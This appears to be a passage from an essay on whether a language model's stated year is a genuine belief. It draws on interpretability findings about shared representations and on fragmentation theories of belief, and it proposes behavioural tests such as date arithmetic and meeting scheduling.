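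The case for treating the model's statement as its belief is stronger than the statement's record suggests. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude's reports and much of its multi-step reasoning use the same representations, those in the J-space. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must first work out that the animal is a spider. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the J-space changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 90 such problems, swapping the J-space part of the unstated step's representation changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of cases. Swapping the rest of the representation did so in 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when the researchers kept the swap from affecting the J-space. If the model represents the year it states in the same way as the spider, it also reasons with that year.

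However, a model may just be copying "2026" from its prompt. To distinguish copying from reasoning, a researcher could give the date as 2026 and then ask, without repeating it, how old someone born in 2000 will turn this year. If the model answers 26, and gets many similar questions right, the stated year functions at least partly as a belief, whatever verb tenses the model uses.

One can also argue against attributing a single belief about the year to the model. Van Adrichem and colleagues could change either year without changing the other, and their ablations found no shared pathway. On this view, asking which year the model really believes is like asking whether Jack really knows his neighbour's name. Critics can object that this account fits any inconsistency if each question gets its own row in the table. Elga and Rayo anticipate this objection by requiring that the conditions be fine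 enough to account for what the subject does, yet coarse enough to describe it systematically.

Verb tense should have its own row by that standard, because six other templates also produced a consistent change of tense. Ten prompts gave the scattered years from the base version of OLMo2-1B, and a separate row for each would only list the model's answers. A model's failure to apply a date does not by itself show that its beliefs are divided, because limited access has other possible causes. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from a rival account of why people cannot always use information they have.

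A developer may still need to decide, for instance, whether a model handles dates well enough to manage a calendar. The useful test is to have it schedule meetings. If it puts next month's meetings in the right year, its choice of verb after "In 2024 there" is no reason to reject it. But correctly stating the current year doesn't make up for scheduling those meetings in 2024.
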